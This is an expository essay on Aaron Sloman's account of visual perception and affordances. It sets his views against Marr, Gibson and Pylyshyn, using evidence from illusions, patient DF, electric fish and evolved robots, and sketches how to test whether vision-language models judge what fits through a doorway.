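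Recent AI also counts against the broad version of the claim. Systems trained on large bodies of data now write formal proofs, and a proof rules out every counterexample. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) wrote that generative AI had mastered statistical pattern matching and was "rapidly conquering" formal proof. Sloman could reply that his claim was about how people found geometrical truths before there were axioms, not about formal proof. He had always accepted that computers can derive theorems from axioms.

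Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave that reply some support by arguing that large language models lack a mechanism for *abduction*, coming up with a new explanatory hypothesis. His case study was Einstein's route to general relativity. The discovery of neusis was a similar step, since it went beyond the existing axioms. However, Zahavy's position paper is built around one historical case, and even if today's models lack this mechanism, other systems that learn from data might have it.

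Sloman was right that no number of failed attempts can prove that something is impossible. But systems trained on statistics can still reason about impossibility, as they already do in formal mathematics.

### Sloman's verdict on AI, and how to test it now

Sloman's harshest judgements of computer vision date from the 2000s, before the vision-language models that now answer questions about photographs, so they are not evidence about what such models can do. In 2006 he and his colleagues reported that, after extensive enquiry, they could find no AI system that saw the surface of something like a cup well enough to understand what it implied for action. Two years later Sloman wrote that computer models and neural theories were "very far from explaining" the functions of vision. He thought the field needed new ideas about mechanisms more than new laboratory data.

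Researchers have also taken up Sloman's question of how a robot could detect that a picture shows an impossible object. In 1934 the Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew such a picture, an arrangement of blocks that looks solid but could not exist. Each block sits properly next to its neighbours, but a viewer who follows them all the way round finds that the depths contradict one another, as if a block had to be nearer than itself. Dodik's *Modeling Human Vision with Differential Geometry* describes work on representing these objects in a computer in a way that reflects how people perceive them. The representation keeps the local geometry of each part even though the parts cannot fit together in three dimensions. This lets a program encode an impossible object, but detecting one in an ordinary picture is a further task.

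A researcher could turn the armchair example into a test for a current model by showing it photographs of chairs and doorways and asking whether each chair will go through, and which way round. The test should not include measurements, because the model could compare the numbers and ignore the picture. Some chairs should be deeper than they are wide, since these may go through facing forwards but jam sideways. A model that has only learned the common advice to turn furniture sideways would get them wrong.

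A high score on such a test would show that the model can get relative sizes from a picture and use them correctly in unfamiliar cases. It would not show that the model represents the chair turning, since it could estimate two lengths and compare them. It also would not show that the model understands why a chair that is too wide must jam. An explanation in words would not show this either, because the model's training data may include many such explanations. Sloman made a similar point when he wrote that explaining the ancient mathematical discoveries requires more than getting machines to pass the same examinations as people.

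To learn about the mechanism, researchers would have to look inside the model. They could find the activity that encodes the doorway's width, change it gradually, and check whether the answer flips just when the doorway becomes narrower than the chair is deep. If it does, that would be good evidence that the model uses the ordering of the two sizes. A low score would be just as hard to interpret without this work, because a model might reason well about what fits but misjudge the sizes in the photograph.

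## Where Sloman parts from Marr and Gibson, and the evidence

Sloman disagreed with Marr about what vision provides, and with Gibson about whether an animal needs an internal encoding of what it sees. His argument against Marr begins with two familiar drawings.

### The cube and the duck-rabbit

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire cube. If people keep looking at it, it usually flips, so that the front face seems to move to the back and the edges change their slant. The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head that can look like a duck's or a rabbit's. When it flips, the two long shapes on one side change from a bill to ears and the animal faces the other way, but nothing seems to move nearer or farther away.

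Sloman used these pictures against Marr's claim that vision is essentially about shape and spatial layout. Marr's view can explain the cube, because both ways of seeing it are arrangements of edges in space. But the geometry stays the same when the duck-rabbit switches from one animal to the other, so a purely geometric description leaves out what changed. Sloman added that a viewer can see something as "facing this way" only by taking it to be a creature that perceives.

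One reply is that the duck-rabbit changes only in the viewer's judgement, after seeing has finished. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argued that a part of the visual system, which he called early vision, works out the layout of surfaces without access to what the person knows or wants. Knowledge can affect the result only before early vision, when the person directs attention to a place or feature, and after it, when the person uses memory to recognise the shape. If this is right, early vision could produce the same head both times, and the viewer could match it from memory first to a duck and then to a rabbit.

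Illusions give Pylyshyn's view some support. People still see one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion as longer, even when they have measured both and know they are equal. Pylyshyn also cited a 1985 experiment by Reynolds with pictures of objects broken into fragments. Only 9% of people saw an object if nobody had told them there was one to find. Telling them what kind of object it was made them more likely to recognise it, but no quicker. People who flip a figure on purpose may do it by attending to a different part of the drawing, without their beliefs changing how it looks.

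Sloman answered that the new content stays in registration with the optic array. The viewer sees the duck's bill where those lines are, and it moves if someone slides the page. Seeing the duck therefore differs from merely concluding something about the picture, such as "this drawing is old", because a conclusion like that has no location in the scene.

This is a good reason not to treat the duck as a thought detached from what the viewer sees, but it does not show that vision produced it. Suppose someone hides a key under one of three identical cups. They think of the key as being under that cup, even as the cup moves, but the cup looks no different from the other two.

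Pylyshyn's position was also closer to Sloman's than it first appears. He left open whether early vision could output causal relations, a primitive sense of danger or some of Gibson's affordances, provided it did not have to use long-term memory. He also thought that a judgement people make often enough could become automatic, lose its access to memory and so become part of the visual system. Recognising printed words was one possible example. Sloman's account of sight-reading music requires a similar process. The two still differ over whether such rich output is normal, as Sloman believed, or an addition to a system that mainly represents surfaces.

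Recordings from monkeys, which Pylyshyn also discussed, fit parts of both views. David Perrett and colleagues found cells in the temporal cortex that fired when an experimenter left the room, but not when the experimenter made similar movements that were not towards the door. The cells fired equally whatever the departure meant to the monkey, which sometimes did not care and sometimes made threats. So these cells respond to more than the shape of a body, although Marr could count movement towards a door as spatial. The equal firing fits Pylyshyn's view but does not count against Sloman's, because his proto-affordances are also independent of anyone's goals.

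Philosophers have approached the same dispute through conscious experience. In a 2014 chapter, Susanna Siegel argued that experience can represent affordances as well as features such as colour and texture. In *Does Perception Have Content?*, a review of the book containing the chapter, Jackson (2015) wrote that philosophers had mostly used affordances to argue against the view that perception represents the world. Siegel was especially interested in experiences in which a thing seems to demand an action. For example, a person who hears music as inviting them to dance may or may not feel moved to do so. Siegel argued that when they do feel moved, their experience also represents them as answerable to the invitation.

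In *Experiencing Mandates*, Mitchell (2021) objected that representing a demand is not enough to capture how the demand feels, and added to the account a felt readiness of the body to act. In *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, Hansen defends the view that people perceptually experience what objects afford.

These arguments cannot settle the disagreement between Sloman and Pylyshyn, because they are about what experience is like. Mitchell explicitly set aside how perceptual systems work, and Pylyshyn warned that people cannot tell by reflecting on an experience which parts came from vision and which from belief. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to show that the visual system itself processes the same lines differently when a viewer starts to see them as a rabbit, and that a shift of attention does not explain the difference.

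### Seeing what cannot exist

Sloman also objected to Marr's last stage, the 3-D model, using Reutersvärd's picture of impossible blocks. No three-dimensional model could have the arrangement that people see in the picture, so he argued that what they see cannot be such a model. He thought a percept was more like a set of partial descriptions, which can contradict one another.

Suppose a picture of four blocks in a ring makes A look one unit nearer the viewer than B, B one unit nearer than C, C one unit nearer than D, and D one unit nearer than A. Each of these relations is possible by itself, but together they imply that A is four units nearer than itself, which is a contradiction.

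Whether this also counts against Marr's 2½-D sketch depends on what the sketch records. If it gives each block a single distance, it cannot represent the picture, because four numbers cannot each be smaller than the next all the way round a ring. If it records only the slant of each surface and the jump in depth at each edge, it can represent all four steps, and the contradiction will go unnoticed until some process adds them up. Marr's sketch contains both kinds of information, but its distances are rough, so it could probably represent most of what people see in Reutersvärd's picture.

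Marr could therefore accept Sloman's point and say that a viewer of the picture forms a sketch but never a complete 3-D model. Sloman's argument counts against the idea that everything people see is a 3-D model, but it does not show that the brain never builds one for an object such as a mug.

The picture has a consistent interpretation, since an ordinary object with a gap in the ring could produce the same image from exactly the right position. People do not normally see that object. Human vision seems to interpret the parts in ways that make sense locally, even when a consistent interpretation of the whole is available.

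Pylyshyn described a similar effect with real objects. The Ames window is a trapezium that looks like a rectangular window seen at an angle. When it rotates, it appears to swing back and forth, but a rod fixed through it appears to go all the way round, so viewers see the rod pass through the solid frame. Pylyshyn concluded that early vision follows principles of optics and geometry but rarely uses the fact that solid objects cannot pass through one another.

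The rod in the window supports Sloman's claim that percepts can be inconsistent, but it is awkward for his theory of proto-affordances. If people see constraints on change, the frame should appear to stop the rod, and it does not. Sloman could reply that the part of his labyrinthine design that tracks motion need not agree with the part that detects obstacles. But the illusion suggests that people grasp at least some constraints after the stage that works out how things are moving.

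### Patient DF and the two visual pathways

In 1991, the computer vision researchers Aloimonos and Rosenfeld stated the case for a single description, writing that with an accurate representation of the three-dimensional world and its properties, "we can perform any visual task". Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski quoted this in *A Critique of Pure Vision* as an example of the orthodoxy they opposed. They argued that people represent in detail only what is relevant at the moment, and move their eyes every 200 or 300 milliseconds to pick up more.

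The best-known evidence against a single description comes from a woman known as DF, who lost most of her ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner tested her over many years. Pylyshyn reported that DF performed at chance both when picking out a line with the same tilt as one in front of her and when showing the tilt with her hand. But when she put her hand or a thin card through a tilted slot, she turned it correctly as she moved it towards the slot, with the same pattern of movement as anyone else. She could not show the width of solid blocks with her finger and thumb, but she opened her hand by the right amount when she reached to pick them up.

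Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain has two visual pathways. The ventral pathway runs towards the temporal lobe and serves recognition, while the dorsal pathway runs towards the parietal lobe and serves *on-line control*, the use of vision to steer a movement while it is under way. DF's damage was mainly to the ventral pathway. In 1918 the neurologist Gordon Holmes had described the reverse pattern in a man with a gunshot wound, who could recognise objects and words but could not use his sight to reach for things.

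A similar split can appear in people without brain damage. In 1981 Wong and Mack showed people a target inside a frame. Both jumped in the same direction, but the frame jumped farther, so the target seemed to jump the opposite way. People's eyes still followed the target in its real direction. If they had to wait before moving their eyes, they looked in the direction the target had seemed to jump. The system that moved the eyes could apparently use accurate information only for a short time.

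In 2012 Thomas Schenk suggested that DF grasped well because she felt each block at the end of her reach and could use touch to correct herself. When he used a mirror so that she saw a block but closed her fingers on nothing, her grip stopped matching the block's size. Goodale, Milner and others then gave her an object to touch that stayed the same width while the block she saw varied, and her grip again matched the block she saw. She seems to need to touch something, but she was not simply learning each block's size by feel.

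Visual illusions are weaker evidence for separate pathways than they once seemed. A 1995 experiment by Aglioti and colleagues suggested that a size illusion alters people's judgements but not their grip. In 2016 Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories and found that the illusion does affect grasping.

Researchers often called the two visual pathways the "what" and "where" pathways. Sloman thought these names were misleading, because the main difference might be which part of the mind uses the information. Different parts may use it for reflexes, for planning, for steering a movement continuously, or for aiming a throw that cannot be corrected afterwards.

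DF's results fit this suggestion well. The tilt of a line and the tilt of a slot are the same kind of property, and she could use it to post a card but not to report what she saw. But her case does not show that people have the many separate connections Sloman proposed. Pylyshyn thought the evidence was compatible with one visual system that works out depth and shape and then sends different outputs to recognition and to action. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the processing differs as well as the destination.

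### Does anyone see true shape?

A single description could also fail because it is inaccurate. In a 2012 essay on Marr and Gibson, the psychologist William Warren argued that Marr had assumed vision recovers Euclidean shape, meaning true relative lengths and angles. Warren wrote that experiments since Marr had shown that people do not recover it. They reliably see qualitative shape, such as hills, dales and ridges, but are much worse at judging exact proportions in depth.

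For example, a round mug 8 cm across might look 8 cm wide but only 6 cm from front to back. The viewer would still see correctly that it curves away on both sides and has a handle. Todd and Petrov have described how the concept of shape can be based on either Euclidean or non-Euclidean geometry, so Marr's followers could still claim that vision delivers shape without claiming that the shape is Euclidean.

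A less exact description could still be shared, so Warren's evidence does not by itself support separate connections. The squashed description of the mug would be good enough for recognizing it and deciding which shelf it belongs on, but not for gripping it from front to back, because the fingers would open too little. The system that controls the hand would need a better measurement, or would have to correct the grip as the fingers approached.

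A positive argument for a shared description is that it could also support new tasks. A person can use a mug to hold a door open without having done so before, but a visual system with separate connections only for familiar tasks might provide nothing useful. *A computational and evolutionary perspective on the role of representation* (1994) replied to researchers who wanted to replace scene reconstruction with task-driven vision. It argued that they would gain practical function but sacrifice general vision, for which reconstruction was still a promising framework.

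Sloman can accept some of this, since his design includes shared early processing and proto-affordances that serve many goals. The evidence fits this kind of mixed design better than it fits a single finished model of the scene.

### Does seeing need representations?

Sloman agreed with Gibson that the optic array contains information about affordances, but he thought an animal needs something inside it to encode that information in order to use it. For example, someone might look into the hall, see that there is room for the armchair, and walk back to fetch it. They can no longer see the hall, so some state of the person has to store the fact that the chair will fit.

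Gibson's followers have a good answer to a different argument for representations. Textbooks often argue that because infinitely many scenes could produce the same image, the brain must add knowledge to work out which one is there. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, replied that this makes it hard to explain how an animal could have got that knowledge. He defended Gibson's hypothesis that for every property an animal can perceive, some pattern in the stimulation specifies it under the conditions in which the animal lives.

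One of Warren's examples was an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which surrounds itself with a weak electric field. A nearby object changes the voltage on part of the fish's skin, producing an electric "shadow". The shadow is wider if the object is larger or farther away, so its width alone does not show the object's distance. But the steepness of the shadow's edge, divided by the height of its peak, falls with distance and, at a given distance, is the same for most sizes, shapes and materials.

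Researchers trained the fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, and the fish chose by this ratio even when it was misleading. A metal sphere 3 cm away produces the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away, and the fish treated the sphere as if it were 4.5 cm away. Perfect metal spheres are rare where the fish live, so the ratio normally works.

The fish shows that interpreting an apparently ambiguous signal may not require extra knowledge. But the fish's nervous system still has to get the ratio from thousands of receptors and use it to control swimming. Sloman uses "representation" broadly enough to include any internal state that does this. Gibson's account of the information in light is also compatible with computation. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* puts that account in precise mathematical terms, supports the view that vision is a well-posed problem, and uses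 a computer to separate and track objects.

Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, made a more radical challenge. They worked at Sussex, where Sloman's group had built Popeye, and examined robots and simulated agents that researchers had evolved rather than designed. In this procedure, researchers start with random strings of characters, each specifying a controller. They score each controller's behaviour, breed the better ones by mixing their strings, add random changes, and repeat this over many generations. They choose the robot's task but not how the robot performs it.

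One simulated robot with only two light sensors evolved to find the centre of a round room with a black wall. Its controller was a small network with feedback, so past inputs could affect its present state. Analysts could explain how the network and the room together brought the robot to the centre, but found no stored picture of the goal and no step that compared the current view with one. Cliff and Noble knew of no analysis of such machines that had found representations in the conventional sense.

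They used a thought experiment from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg to show how easily an observer could be wrong about this. A wheeled robot with two light sensors turns towards a lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. It contains only an amplified wire from the left sensor to the right motor and another from the right sensor to the left motor. If the lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings left. An engineer might wrongly suppose that the robot measures the light on each side, compares the values and chooses a direction.

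Sloman could say that the current in each wire encodes the brightness on one side. By that standard, though, almost any machine that responds to light has representations, and his claim against Gibson is true mainly because of how he uses the word. Cliff and Noble wanted a stricter definition, which required that a representation be able to misrepresent something and have a user that reads it. They thought that describing a robot as using representations risked assuming a little observer inside it.

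The electric fish appears to meet the first condition because it misjudges the distance of a metal sphere, although Cliff and Noble might say that only an outside observer can call this an error. On the second condition, they accepted that the parts of a conventionally engineered system can form and exchange representations. Sloman thought minds were organised this way, with several parts each using information for its own purposes. DF could use the tilt of a slot for one purpose but not another, which is some evidence that Sloman was right about human brains.

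Cliff and Noble acknowledged two weaknesses in their evidence: most of the researchers who had failed to find representations already doubted that the notion was useful, and the tasks were very simple. They denied that harder tasks would require representations, but none of the tasks they described involved planning around something out of sight. According to *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world*, such planning is the clear case: animals evidently use representations when they retrieve an object that is out of view, although nobody yet knows what form those representations take.

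Seeing possible changes raises the same difficulty. Warren argued that the light specifies whether a gap is passable, scaled to the animal's own actions. This could explain how a person walks through a doorway without building a model of it. It is much harder to find a pattern in the light that specifies whether an armchair would fit through the doorway if it were given a quarter turn.
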